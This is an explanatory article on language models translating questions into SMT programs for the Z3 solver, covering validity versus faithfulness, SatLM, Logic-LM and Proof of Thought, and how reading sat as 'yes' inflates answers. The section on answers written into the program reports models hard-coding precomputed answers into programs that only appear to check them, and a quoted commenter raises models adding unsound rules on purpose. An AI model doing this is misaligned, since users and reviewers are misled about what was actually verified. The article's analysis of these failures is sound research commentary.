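# Language models that write SMT programs as checkable reasoning, and the problem of unchecked facts and rules

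## What a solver proves and what it takes on trust

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reason by producing text, and nothing guarantees that each step follows from the ones before it. Some researchers and companies therefore use a language model only to translate a question from ordinary language into a short logic program of facts, rules and a goal, which is called autoformalization. Separate software then works out whether the goal follows from the facts and rules. Many of them use an SMT solver for this. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, an area of automated deduction traditionally used to verify software. An SMT solver takes a set of logical formulas, which may include numbers, and determines whether they can all be true together.

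Z3, an open-source solver developed by Microsoft Research, is one of the most widely used. Bjørner's *Recent Trends in SMT and Z3* lists program verification, software testing and the checking of network configurations among its applications. Solvers differ considerably in how they work internally, but most read the same text language, SMT-LIB. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines version 2.7 of the language and gives a small example. A script declares some whole numbers and asserts that x is greater than y, y is greater than z, and z is greater than x. The solver returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable, because no choice of numbers makes all three statements true. When the script withdraws the third statement, the solver returns "sat".

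The author didn't have to write down that "greater than" carries over from x to z, because that rule belongs to the theory of the integers, which is built into the solver. This is what "modulo theories" refers to. The theory fixes the meanings of numerals and arithmetic signs in advance. Everything else in a program gets its meaning from the formulas the author writes.

### A returns policy as a program

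Suppose the source text is: "Items returned within 30 days are refunded. Ana returned her kettle after 40 days." The question is whether Ana gets a refund. A faithful translation, meaning one whose formulas match the text with nothing added and nothing lost, might look like this:

```
(set-logic ALL)

; vocabulary
(declare-sort Item 0)
(declare-const kettle Item)
(declare-fun days (Item) Int)
(declare-fun refunded (Item) Bool)

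; rule: items returned within 30 days are refunded
(assert (forall ((x Item))
  (=> (<= (days x) 30) (refunded x))))

; fact: Ana returned her kettle after 40 days
(assert (= (days kettle) 40))
```

Barrett and his co-authors chose the notation mainly because computers can parse it easily, and human readability came second. Operators come before the things they apply to, so `(<= (days x) 30)` means that the number of days for x is at most 30. Text after a semicolon is a comment, which the solver skips.

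The first block only introduces names. `declare-sort` creates a type, here items, and `declare-const` introduces a constant, which names one particular item. The two `declare-fun` lines introduce a function from items to whole numbers (the days between purchase and return) and a function from items to true or false. Ana does not appear because the answer does not depend on who returned the kettle.

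The two `assert` commands carry the content. In ordinary logical notation they read:

∀x (days(x) ≤ 30 → refunded(x))

days(kettle) = 40

The rule covers every item and the fact concerns only one, but the solver treats both as axioms, statements that the program asserts and the solver accepts without proof. The standard requires only that an asserted formula be well-sorted, meaning that its types fit together. Asserting that the kettle's number of days equals "true" therefore produces an error, while asserting that it equals 4,000 is accepted whether or not that number is correct.

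The English words in the program also carry no meaning for the solver. Microsoft's *Uninterpreted Functions and Constants*, a page of the official Z3 guide, explains that a declared name may take any interpretation consistent with the formulas about it. Replacing `refunded` with `q17` throughout would not change any verdict. A reader, however, may infer from the names a lot of knowledge about shop-keeping that the formulas do not contain. The same page notes that functions in this logic have a value for every input, so the program assigns a number of days even to items that nobody has returned. This does no harm here but could in a larger program.

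### Why the test starts by denying the goal

The goal is `(refunded kettle)`. A model of the axioms is an interpretation of the declared names that makes every axiom true. The axioms entail the goal if it is true in all of their models.

There are usually infinitely many models, so nobody can go through them one at a time. But a solver is good at searching for a single model, and that turns out to be enough. Add the negation of the goal to the axioms and search. If a model turns up, it is a counterexample, a situation in which the axioms hold and the goal fails. If no model exists, the goal cannot fail while the axioms hold, and so the axioms entail it. With A for the axioms and G for the goal:

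A entails G exactly when A together with ¬G is unsatisfiable.

Barrett and colleagues state that a formula is valid in a theory exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable in that theory. *Propositional Logic*, a tutorial page on Z3, uses this equivalence to show that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. An answer of "unsat" for the negated formula therefore proves the original formula, even though it looks like a failure message.

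For Ana's kettle there are two goals worth testing, the refund and its refusal:

```
(push 1)
(assert (not (refunded kettle)))  ; suppose no refund
(check-sat)                       ; sat: refund not proved
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (refunded kettle))        ; suppose a refund
(check-sat)                       ; sat: refusal not proved
(pop 1)
```

The `push` and `pop` commands open and discard a temporary layer, so the assumption made for one test does not carry over to the next. Both tests return sat. After each, the command `get-model` would print the situation the solver has found. In both situations the kettle came back after 40 days, but only one includes a refund. Both fit the axioms because the rule concerns returns within 30 days, and an if–then statement is true whenever its condition is false.

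So the faithful program doesn't determine whether Ana gets a refund. A hasty author could easily miss this by asserting the axioms together with `(refunded kettle)`, seeing `sat`, and reporting that Ana gets her money. But `sat` shows only that the axioms allow the refund, and they also allow a refusal. The result would tell us that the shop may refund her, but not whether it must.

A solver can also return a third verdict, "unknown", which supports no conclusion about the goal. Microsoft's *Basic Commands*, the guide's introduction to Z3 scripts, describes it as the response when Z3 cannot determine satisfiability. The solver may have run out of memory, or its methods may be unable to decide the formulas. For some theories, such as the theory of arrays, no procedure can decide every formula that contains quantifiers such as "for all".

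### Five edits

Each of the following edits starts from the faithful program and changes one thing.

Suppose first that the translator mistypes 40 as 20. The fact becomes `(= (days kettle) 20)`, so the kettle now meets the condition of the 30-day rule, and assuming there was no refund contradicts that rule. The solver returns unsat, which proves the refund.

An invented rule with an invented fact to match has the same effect:

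```
(declare-fun bought-by-member (Item) Bool)
(assert (forall ((x Item))
  (=> (bought-by-member x) (refunded x))))
(assert (bought-by-member kettle))
```

The source text doesn't mention a loyalty scheme, but the lines are well-formed, and the refund follows from them regardless of the number of days. Such lines are fabricated axioms, meaning statements asserted with no basis in the text. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of language models in legal reasoning, found models introducing them.

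A less clear-cut edit adds the word "only":

```
(assert (forall ((x Item))
  (=> (refunded x) (<= (days x) 30))))
```

The added line requires every refunded item to have been returned within 30 days. The kettle was not, so assuming a refund yields unsat, and the solver has proved that the kettle gets no refund. The shop's policy does not state this rule, and the shop may well give refunds on other grounds, such as faulty goods. Most people would probably still read the policy this way, because announcing refunds within 30 days does seem to imply that there are none later. The added line is a bridging assumption, an unstated premise needed to get from the text to the conclusion. Whether it is legitimate depends on facts about shops and language that the program does not contain.

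Z3 does not treat a statement as false just because it cannot be derived. Prolog, an older logic programming language, does, so programmers who know it may expect the "only" to be implied. In a blog post on logic programming in Z3, Zucker gives the solver two links in a network, from point 0 to point 1 and from point 1 to point 2, with the usual rules for building paths out of links. Z3 returns a model with a path from every point to every other, because the rules state when there must be a path but never when there must not. One repair is to collect all the rules that lead to a given conclusion and change "if" to "if and only if", which for the kettle amounts to the "only" edit. Zucker shows that even this can fail, because a path can be justified by circular reasoning that assumes the same path.

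A different kind of trouble arises when the program contains both numbers, perhaps because the model drew them from two passages of a long document:

```
(assert (= (days kettle) 40))
(assert (= (days kettle) 20))
```

A function has one value for each input, so these lines imply that 40 equals 20, and the axioms have no model. Adding another formula cannot create one. The tests for the refund and the refusal therefore both return unsat, as would a test for the claim that the kettle came back after 7,000 days. By the definition of entailment, all three claims are proved, because anything follows from a contradiction. The solver gives no warning that the axioms are contradictory.

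In the last and crudest edit, the translator asserts the goal as a fact, `(assert (refunded kettle))`. The test result is then correct: the refund follows from the premises, because it is one of them.

| Program | Axioms alone | Supposing no refund | Supposing a refund | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | sat | sat | sat | neither |
| 40 mistyped as 20 | sat | unsat | sat | refund |
| Loyalty rule and fact invented | sat | unsat | sat | refund |
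| "Only within 30 days" added | sat | sat | unsat | refusal |
| Both 20 and 40 asserted | unsat | unsat | unsat | refund, refusal and everything else |
| Refund asserted as a fact | sat | unsat | sat | refund |

The column "Axioms alone" is a consistency check. The author runs `check-sat` before adding any supposition, and an unsat result means that the axioms contradict each other. The check takes one line and is worth including because contradictions can be harder to see than two different numbers. Barrett and his co-authors point out in a footnote that the standard permits a definition that makes a function's value the opposite of itself, which makes the whole program unsatisfiable. But of the five edits, the check catches only the clash between 20 and 40. The other four programs are consistent, since a kettle returned after 20 days or a loyalty scheme involves no contradiction.

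If the author labels each assertion, the solver can also list a set of assertions that is enough for the contradiction, using the command `get-unsat-core` after an unsat verdict. For the loyalty edit, the list could contain only the invented rule, the invented fact and the denied goal, and a careful reader would be suspicious that the 30-day rule was missing. When the refund itself is an axiom, the list can shrink to that axiom and its denial. With the mistyped number, however, the list contains the 30-day rule, the number of days and the denied goal, just as it would in a correct proof about a kettle returned after 20 days. The reader can find this mistake only by comparing the program with the text.

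Every edit except the mistyped number only adds lines. An extra axiom can rule out models but never create new ones, so whatever was provable before remains provable, and more may become provable. Anyone who wants a particular verdict can always get it by adding assertions.

### Validity, faithfulness and truth

A verdict raises three separate questions: whether it follows from the axioms (validity), whether the axioms match the source text and the goal matches what the user asked (faithfulness), and whether the axioms are true of the world (truth). An SMT solver settles only validity, because it has no access to the source text or the world.

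*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) similarly divides the process into stages. A language model formalizes the question, a solver decides it, and a language model narrates the result to the user. The solver's guarantee applies only to the second stage. Inventing a loyalty scheme is an error in formalizing. Telling Ana that she will get her money because the solver returned sat is an error in narrating, and it can happen even when the program is flawless.

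Even in the deciding stage, a bug in the solver can produce a wrong verdict. Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, spent six months testing 27 programs, mostly compilers but also Z3, with automatically generated inputs. They reported 135 bugs, of which maintainers have fixed 74. In a test by refutation, a wrong unsat is worse than a wrong sat, because it accepts a conclusion that doesn't follow, whereas a wrong sat only misses one that does. A good defence against both is for the solver to output a certificate with its verdict, a model for sat or a proof for unsat, which a separate and much simpler program can check. No comparable certificate exists for the step from English to formulas, and for the programs considered here that step is a much more likely source of error than a bug in Z3.

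Faithfulness to the text is also different from truth. If Ana misremembered and the receipt shows 28 days, the program with 40 in it matches the text but is wrong about the world. The shop may also run a loyalty scheme that the text omits, in which case the "invented" axioms are true even though the translator had no grounds for them. The word "sound", which is common in this field, means different things for solvers and arguments. A solver is sound if it proves only what follows from the axioms, whereas an argument is sound if it is valid and its axioms are also true. A sound solver can therefore deliver an unsound argument, as it does when a number in the axioms is mistyped.

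Faithfulness looks like the more tractable of the two questions that the solver leaves open, since the translation can be compared with the source text. Still, *FOL-Proof* (2026), which proposes a way to check translations into logic, starts from the observation that a well-formed logical sentence may not be faithful to its source. Often there is also no single right formula. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example of a requirement that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated". A language model might translate "authenticated" as requiring any valid credential, or certificates from both sides of the connection, or such certificates plus a signed token. These formulas are not equivalent, and which one the requirement's writer meant depends on the context.

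Acar and Goldweber argue that a formula can be safe to use without matching the intended meaning exactly, depending on the direction in which it errs. A formula used as an assumption, such as an axiom in the refund program, should claim no more than the intended meaning guarantees. If the translator writes 60 days instead of 30, the rule becomes stronger than the text, and the solver proves a refund for Ana that the text does not support. If the translator writes 14, the rule becomes weaker. The solver can then no longer prove the refund owed to someone who returned a kettle after 20 days, but it does not prove any refund that the text rules out. A user who takes "not proved" to mean "no" would still be misled. The goal should instead claim no less than the intended meaning. If Ana asks whether the shop owes her the full price and the goal only mentions a refund of some amount, a proof of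 the goal establishes less than she asked.

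## SatLM and puzzles that state all their facts

The method is easiest to apply to puzzles that state everything needed to solve them. In *SATLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the constraints of such problems and left the reasoning to Z3. Their test problems included arithmetic word problems, questions about family relations and logic games from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

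Ye and colleagues did no further training. Their main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model specialised in code. Each prompt began with a few problems for which they had written the formulas by hand (eight for the LSAT), and the model continued the pattern for a new problem. It wrote in a simplified form of Python, which a small script converted into input for Z3. In many of the examples, each sentence of the problem appears as a comment above its formula, and they found that this made the translations more faithful.

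### Five students and three cities

A game from the December 1992 LSAT shows the steps. In the opening sentence, which appears on 7Sage's *LSAT 18*, a test-preparation page, each of five students will visit exactly one of three cities in March. The remaining conditions, which students and tutors discuss on the forum of PowerScore, another test-preparation company, are the comments in this program. It follows SatLM's notation:

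```
students = [Hubert, Lori, Paul, Regina, Sharon]
cities = [Montreal, Toronto, Vancouver]
visits = Function(students, cities)

# Sharon and Paul visit different cities
visits(Sharon) != visits(Paul)
# Hubert and Regina visit the same city
visits(Hubert) == visits(Regina)
# Lori does not visit Vancouver
visits(Lori) != Vancouver
# If Paul visits Vancouver, so does Hubert
Implies(visits(Paul) == Vancouver, visits(Hubert) == Vancouver)
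# Nobody visits a city alone
ForAll(c: cities, Count([s:students], visits(s) == c) != 1)

# If Regina visits Toronto, must Lori visit Montreal?
solve(Implies(visits(Regina) == Toronto, visits(Lori) == Montreal))
```

Declaring `visits` as a function ensures that each student visits exactly one city, so the program needs no formula for this. The two lists make the three cities distinct and rule out a fourth. Without them, Z3 could treat Montreal and Toronto as two names for the same place.

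To test the goal, suppose that Regina visits Toronto and Lori does not visit Montreal. Lori can't visit Vancouver, so she is in Toronto too, and so is Hubert. Sharon and Paul must be in different cities, so at least one of them is outside Toronto, and that student is alone. This breaks the last rule, so the supposition is unsatisfiable and the goal is proved. A tutor at PowerScore reaches the same answer by noticing that Hubert and Regina always travel with either Sharon or Paul, never with Lori. The program contains neither that observation nor any other step in the argument.

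Such puzzles suit the method because a reader can compare every axiom with a sentence in the text, and needs no knowledge of Canada to check the program. This checking can reveal mistakes. In Ye and colleagues' own example program for another LSAT game, about nine medical treatments, option A names treatments F and M, but the formula for that option uses U and V. The error does no harm because neither pair is the right answer, and anyone who reads the option next to the formula can see it. Readers cannot make this comparison for questions whose facts are not in the text.

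The comparison has to run in both directions, because a translation can also leave a sentence out. Deleting the rule about Paul from the program above changes no answer, because the other rules already put him with either Hubert or Lori, and Lori never goes to Vancouver. Deleting the rule against travelling alone, however, lets Lori join Regina in Toronto, so the solver no longer proves the goal.

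Some of SatLM's test problems were less self-contained than the LSAT games. In a dataset of invented board games, the model had to know that red is a primary colour before a rule would apply. In another example there, the text gives a gecko 13 friends and a rule applies to geckos with more than 8. The program asserts `has_more_than_8_friends(gecko)`, so the model compares 13 with 8 while translating, and the solver cannot check the comparison. Even these harmless additions are bridging assumptions.

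### Removing the solver

SatLM answered 35.0% of the five-option LSAT questions correctly. The same language model got 23.5% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which it writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before answering. To find out how much of such gains came from the solver, Ye and colleagues had the model solve its own formulas without one. In one variant the model worked out the solution in prose, and in another it gave the answer immediately.

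| Accuracy (%) | Word problems needing equations | All school word problems | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 21.0 | 22.2 | 41.2 |
| Chain of thought | 46.5 | 62.7 | 40.8 |
| Step-by-step Python program | 43.4 | 72.8 | 58.9 |
| Formulas, then answer immediately | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.7 |
| Formulas, then solve in prose | 54.5 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Formulas, then solver | 69.4 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

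Even without a solver, writing formulas first beat chain of thought by about 8 points on two of the three sets. Using the solver added another 8 to 19 points. The researchers also examined failures of the prose variant on the problems needing equations, and found that nearly three quarters came from a wrong sequence of steps and the rest from miscalculation.

This is also why they prefer declarative programs, which state what must be true, to step-by-step ones, which state what to compute. One of their examples reads: Jeff bought 6 pairs of shoes and 4 jerseys for $560, and a jersey costs a quarter as much as a pair of shoes. With s and j for the two prices, a declarative translation follows the text:

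6s + 4j = 560

j = s/4

A step-by-step program must instead compute s = 560 / (6 + 4 × ¼), an expression that matches no sentence in the problem. The model has to solve the equations before it can write this expression, and a Python interpreter will run it even if the model solved them incorrectly. With the declarative form, the solver solves the equations, and the program is easier to compare with the text.

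Ye and colleagues suggest that declarative programs are also easier for the model to write. Their evidence is that the model assigned higher probability to these programs than to its step-by-step ones on the equation problems and the family relations, but not on the full set of word problems, many of which already describe the calculation in order. Accuracy follows the same pattern, with the Python programs about a point ahead on the full set. Probability measures difficulty only indirectly, though, so the table is better evidence.

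A solver can also detect some errors. If the formulas contradict each other, or allow several answers to a question that should have one, SatLM gives no answer. On the equation problems, it answered 90.0% of the questions and got 77.1% of those right, whereas step-by-step programs answered 95.8% and got 45.2% of those right. But about a fifth of the equation problems still ended in a wrong answer with no warning. In one, Martin rings a small bell "4 times more than 1/3 as often" as a big bell, and rings the two 52 times in total. The intended reading is a third as often plus 4, which gives 36 rings of the big bell. The model wrote a third multiplied by 4, and the solver found the only solution, about 22.3 rings. If the program had also required whole numbers of rings, there would have been no solution and SatLM would have given no answer.

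### Logic-LM and LINC

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) matches the solver to the type of problem. It uses Pyke, an expert system that chains facts and rules, for simple deduction, and Prover9, a theorem prover, for problems in full first-order logic. It uses a Python constraint solver for ordering puzzles and Z3 for the LSAT games. *LINC* (2023) translates every problem into first-order logic and gives it to a theorem prover.

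Logic-LM also returned the solver's error messages to the model so that it could repair its program. With GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, this raised the share of LSAT programs that ran from 32.6% to 39.8%. Accuracy among the programs that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. The error messages identify malformed formulas but don't reveal when a well-formed formula misstates the puzzle. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote a valid constraint that put Dan and Eve in the wrong order.

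### The method with stronger models

The gains reported in 2023 came from comparisons with models that reasoned poorly on their own. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, repeated the comparison with four stronger models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They allowed one attempt per problem, with no repairs or voting. The solver changed average accuracy over three standard tests by −0.25 to +0.63 percentage points. There was little room for improvement, since every score was above 96% and all four models solved every problem in one test with or without a solver.

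Longer chains of deduction separated the two approaches. Wang and colleagues generated problems that need up to 17 steps:

| Deduction steps | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

At 14 to 17 steps the solver-aided system thus retained 76.7% of its accuracy on the easiest problems, against 62.2% for chain of thought. The solver itself does not get worse at long deductions, so the decline must come mostly from the translations. A longer problem gives the model more chances to use two names for the same property, and one such slip can break the chain. This would lose a proof rather than create a false one, and the results fit. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver-aided system was right on 98% of the problems where the facts settle nothing, but on fewer than 60% of those where the statement is provably true or false.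 (Chain of thought showed a similar imbalance.)

The advantage at this depth may be smaller on natural texts. The researchers had a language model turn logical formulas into English, which probably makes the English easier to turn back into formulas. They call the solver's advantage an upper bound.

For the strongest models, then, accuracy on short puzzles is no longer a reason to use a solver. Using one still helps with long deductions and produces a program that someone else can check, provided the program correctly represents the problem.

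### Answers written into the program

That condition can fail. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 problems of each of four types: scheduling a meeting in shared calendars, planning a trip, planning a day of meetings across a city, and logic grid puzzles. The models either solved a problem directly or wrote a program for it, in plain Python or for Z3, with up to five revisions if the program crashed or found no solution. Programs did worse than direct solving in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type according to the abstract, though the figures in the body add up to 16.

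Most of the errors in meaning were wrongly stated constraints, such as a window from 9 to 16 o'clock where the text has 9 to 18. Missing constraints were rarer. In the student puzzle, a missing rule only prevents a proof, but in planning problems it is more dangerous because the user may get a schedule that breaks the rule. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a model that transcribes seven of nine constraints. The solver then finds the best solution to those seven and reports success.

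Amonkar and colleagues also read 160 of the reasoning texts that two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, produced before writing their programs. In many of these texts, the model worked on the puzzle itself instead of the translation, and sometimes it then hard-coded its answer, so the program just printed it. In a program for a 16-day trip to Bucharest, Lyon and Porto, o3-mini works out the two flight days by hand in the comments, and the code returns a fixed itinerary. The itinerary is correct, but the program doesn't check it, just as the refund program that asserts Ana's refund as a fact doesn't check the refund.

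*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured how common this is. It examined 2,000 attempts by three newer models, using another language model to label the reasoning. In 85% of the attempts, the model did at least some of the solving before it wrote the program. This was usually redundant, because the program then computed the answer again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 copied at least part of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 of these were fully hard-coded. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote 40 of the 47, all for the same type of problem and all in Python, where the model has to program the search itself. Hard-coding was rare, and there is much less evidence of it in programs for Z3.

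Hard-coding is also difficult to notice from results alone. All 26 hard-coded programs with correct answers passed the output test. When the model's own answer was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs was right, compared with 32% of the programs that searched independently.

The 2025 study suggests that the models solve problems they were asked only to translate because training rewards them for reaching solutions. Neither study shows that the models were trying to deceive anyone. Warnings in the prompt reduced the unwanted solving by only about a quarter, although they nearly eliminated GPT-OSS's hard-coded programs. Hiding the numbers and names worked better. The researchers replaced each value in the scheduling problems with a placeholder such as `Person1` or `T1`, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the solving with no loss of accuracy, and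 a model cannot hard-code the answer without the values. The method works only where the values can be separated cleanly from the structure of the problem, and the researchers tried it on just two of their four problem types, calendars and meetings.

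## Proof of Thought and questions whose facts come from the model

*Proof of Thought* (Ganguly, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to ordinary questions that, unlike LSAT games, don't come with the facts needed to answer them. The language model writes the facts and rules from memory, and Z3 evaluates the resulting program. The paper illustrates the task with questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. To answer that one, the model has to identify the relevant facts and recall them, in this case roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented.

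### From a question to a program

Proof of Thought works in three stages. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family reads the question and writes a program in a language the researchers designed for the purpose. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, turns the program into first-order logic formulas, and Z3 evaluates them. If the program doesn't run, the interpreter's error message goes back to the model, which gets two more attempts.

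The language is based on JSON, a widely used format for structured data. Ganguly and colleagues chose it partly because models produce it reliably and partly because they wanted people without training in logic to be able to read the programs. It also puts facts, rules and goals under separate headings, whereas in SMT-LIB all of them are assertions. The paper illustrates the parts with an invented staffing problem:

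| Part | Contents | Staffing example |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts | Types of things | Person, Equipment, Task, Location, Time |
| Functions | Properties and relations, with the types they apply to | `skill_level` takes a person and a task and gives a whole number |
| Constants | Named individuals | Alice, Bob and Charlie; a forklift, a crane and a truck; three workplaces |
| Knowledge base | Particular facts | Alice has task 1, is in warehouse A and has skill level 5 for the task |
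| Rules | General statements | If a person has a task, the rule fixes that person's location |
| Verifications | Statements to test | Every task has somebody assigned; nobody's skill level for an assigned task exceeds 7 |

A program also declares its variables and can include an optimisation problem, such as covering all the tasks with the least total skill. Proof of Thought leaves testing optimisation to future work. The program separates the knowledge base from the rules only for the reader's benefit.

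Because every function declares its types, the interpreter can reject some mistakes before Z3 does any reasoning. The program fails with an error if it applies the skill-level function to the forklift, puts the task where the person should be, or uses a name it never declared. Models do make these mistakes, and the error message gives them something specific to fix.

A wrong value of the right type still passes the type check, as it did with the kettle. The model could assign Alice's task to Bob or give the task a duration of −2, because Time in this example is another name for the real numbers. Ganguly and colleagues note that a program could include a test for negative durations, but someone has to think to add it.

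General rules can also be wrong without anyone noticing. One rule in Proof of Thought's workplace safety programs requires a hard hat for anyone who uses any equipment. The rule is well-typed, and the paper presents its generality as an advantage. But if the program counts staplers as equipment, the rule also requires a hard hat for an office worker using a stapler.

### How sat becomes yes

Z3 returns sat or unsat, but the user wants yes or no. The *DSL Specification* for ProofOfThought, the researchers' software, explains the conversion. The software temporarily adds the statement under test to the axioms and has Z3 check whether they can all be true together. It reports sat as yes and unsat as no. If several tests disagree, or Z3 can't decide, the model has to try again. The worked examples in the 2024 paper use the same conversion.

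This is the shortcut that would have misled a hasty author about Ana's refund, and it doesn't test for entailment. A "yes" shows only that the axioms don't rule the statement out, though a "no" is well founded as long as the axioms are consistent. ProofOfThought's *Backends* documentation describes sat as a "possible scenario", but the user sees only the answer.

| What the axioms imply | Statement added | Its negation added | Answer reported |
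|---|---|---|---|
| Statement must be true | sat | unsat | yes |
| Statement must be false | unsat | sat | no |
| Neither | sat | sat | yes |
| Everything, because they contradict each other | unsat | unsat | no |

The software runs only the test in the second column, so it can't distinguish a proved statement from an undecided one, or a refuted statement from a contradictory program. Ana's kettle belongs in the third row, so the software would answer yes to both "Does the shop refund her?" and "Does the shop refuse?"

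Running both tests would expose the problem, but the prompt instructs the model to write only one test per program because the software treats a mixture of sat and unsat as ambiguous. A settled question produces exactly that mixture, as the first two rows show. If a program contained both tests and both returned sat, the software would count two sats and report yes.

As a result, leaving out a rule can turn a correct "no" into a wrong "yes". The project's standard example is whether Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic politician, would publicly denounce abortion. Simplified a little, the sample axioms in the documentation are:

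democrat(Pelosi)

∀p (democrat(p) → supports(p, abortion))

Nothing here connects supporting something with denouncing it. Z3 can therefore find a model in which Pelosi does both, and the answer comes out as yes. To get the expected "no", the program needs one more rule:

∀p ∀x (supports(p, x) → ¬denounces(p, x))

The sample also contains a false axiom, since some Democrats oppose abortion. The conclusion about Pelosi is still correct, but the axiom would give wrong answers about those Democrats.

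One of the paper's demonstration programs has a more basic fault. It is meant to verify that all workers more than 6 feet up are wearing safety harnesses. In its facts, worker 1 is on the ground with a harness, and worker 2 is at a height of 20, with no mention of a harness. The program then asserts as a rule that every worker above 6 feet wears a harness, and tests that same statement. Z3 returns sat, so the check appears to pass.

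The rule was presumably meant as a regulation about what workers ought to do, but as an axiom it describes what they actually do, so it follows that worker 2 is wearing a harness. If the facts had included that worker 2 has no harness, the axioms would contradict each other and the software would answer no. That answer would be correct, but the software would also answer no to every other question, including whether worker 1 has a harness. The demonstration for high-voltage work is built the same way. In both cases the regulation belongs only among the statements to test, and the facts need to include who is *not* wearing the equipment.

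The paper lists contradictory statements among the errors that the interpreter can detect early. But in the steps the documentation describes, the software adds the rules and then tests the goal, without separately checking that the axioms can all be true at once.

### Facts from memory

When a question comes without a source text, a reader can still compare the program's goal with the question, but can check the axioms only for truth, which takes knowledge of the subject or a search for sources. The label "fabricated axiom" is also less useful here, because none of the axioms is based on a source text. The model may have recalled a fact correctly, recalled it wrongly or made it up, and the program doesn't show which.

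How much a factual error matters depends on the question. One program in the paper tests whether Javier Sotomayor, the high jumper, could jump over an average giraffe's head. Its knowledge base gives his jump as 2.45 metres and the giraffe's height as 5.5 metres. Z3 checks whether the jump is at least as high as the giraffe and returns unsat, so the answer is no. An error in the giraffe's height would hardly matter, since any height above 2.45 metres gives the same result. Z3 contributes little to the answer, which depends mainly on the model choosing the right two quantities and giving roughly correct values for them.

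In another example, the question is whether the Cherokee people sent a delegation to oppose allotment, the US policy of dividing tribal land into individual plots. The system correctly answers yes. The one fact that would settle such a question is practically the answer itself. Z3 will return sat if the model has information about the delegation and writes it down as a fact, but it will also return sat if the model has no such information and the program doesn't mention delegations.

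Ganguly and colleagues state in the introduction that their guarantees are "conditioned on correctness of knowledge base and rule specifications". Elsewhere they describe the logical representations as "the ultimate arbiter of truth and validity", which holds for validity but not for truth. The *Foreword* in ProofOfThought's later documentation promises "mathematically guaranteed correctness" without repeating the condition.

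The condition is the most accurate of these statements, but it is still too weak for "yes" answers. A program may contain only true facts and rules but lack the one that would rule out the claim. The condition would have to require axioms complete enough to settle the question, or the software would have to test the claim's negation as well.

### The StrategyQA test

To measure performance, the researchers took 1,000 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. Within the three attempts, the model produced a program that ran for 824 of them. The paper reports a recall of 91.40% (the share of true statements that the system recognised), a precision of 58.22% (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) and a false positive rate of 53.98%. Together these percentages imply the following counts:

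| | System answered yes | System answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is yes | 340 | 32 |
| Correct answer is no | 244 | 208 |

The system was therefore right on 548 questions, or 66.5% of the 824 for which a program ran and about 55% of the full thousand. Answering "no" to all 824 would have been right 54.9% of the time. Ganguly and colleagues cite a score of 90.2% for PaLM 2, a Google model that reasoned in prose and took a majority vote over several attempts. They do not report how their own model did on the same questions without a solver, so it is unknown whether writing programs helped or hurt accuracy.

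The system answered "yes" to 244 of the 452 questions whose correct answer was "no", a false positive rate of about 54%. This differs from the share of its "yes" answers that were wrong, which was about 42%. A reader of the paper later put the false positive rate slightly too low, at 51%.

The system was right 87% of the time when it answered no, but only 58% of the time when it answered yes. Reading sat as yes would produce this pattern, because a program that leaves the question open always yields a "yes". Wrong facts and badly stated rules must account for some of the errors too, and the paper doesn't separate the causes. A follow-up paper, *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025), attributes the pattern to the models' inclination towards proving satisfiability. But a model that often left out relevant facts would get many false positives from reading sat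 as yes, even without that inclination.

### Photographs of dangerous work

The other test used 103 photographs that Ganguly and colleagues collected from r/OSHA, a Reddit forum named after the US workplace safety agency, where people post pictures of hazardous work. For each picture, the system had to write a program describing the visible people, equipment and safety gear, and decide whether there was a hazard.

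With error messages and repeated attempts, the share of programs that failed to compile fell from 14.6% to zero. The system correctly identified the hazard in 84 of 103 pictures (81.55%), compared with 72% of the compiled programs in the earlier version.

These improvements are only over the system's own earlier results. The researchers also had GPT-4 inspect the pictures by reasoning in prose, using four prompting methods. Ordinary chain of thought missed one hazard and the other three methods missed none, while the system with the solver missed 19. All the pictures showed hazards, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a program that printed "hazard" every time would have scored 100%. The prose methods' near-perfect scores therefore don't show that they can tell dangerous work from safe work, but they do make it hard to argue that the solver helped.

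### Who checks the program?

Programmers discussed these problems in October 2025 in the Hacker News thread *ProofOfThought: LLM-based reasoning using Z3 theorem proving*. A user called ivanbakel observed that such a system offers oversight only in that people can read the program. The user asked "who's going to read a bunch of SMT rules manually" and compare them accurately with the real world, who checks the constants, and what stops the model from adding unsound facts or rules, whether by accident or deliberately to achieve its goal.

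Ivanbakel, also the source of the 51% figure, thought that such a high rate meant the model was either bad at building logical models or kept introducing unsound statements. The conversion of sat into yes suggests another possibility, that the program's statements are all sound but there are too few of them. This strengthens the objection about human readers, because someone checking the Pelosi program line by line may approve each axiom without noticing that a rule about denouncing is missing.

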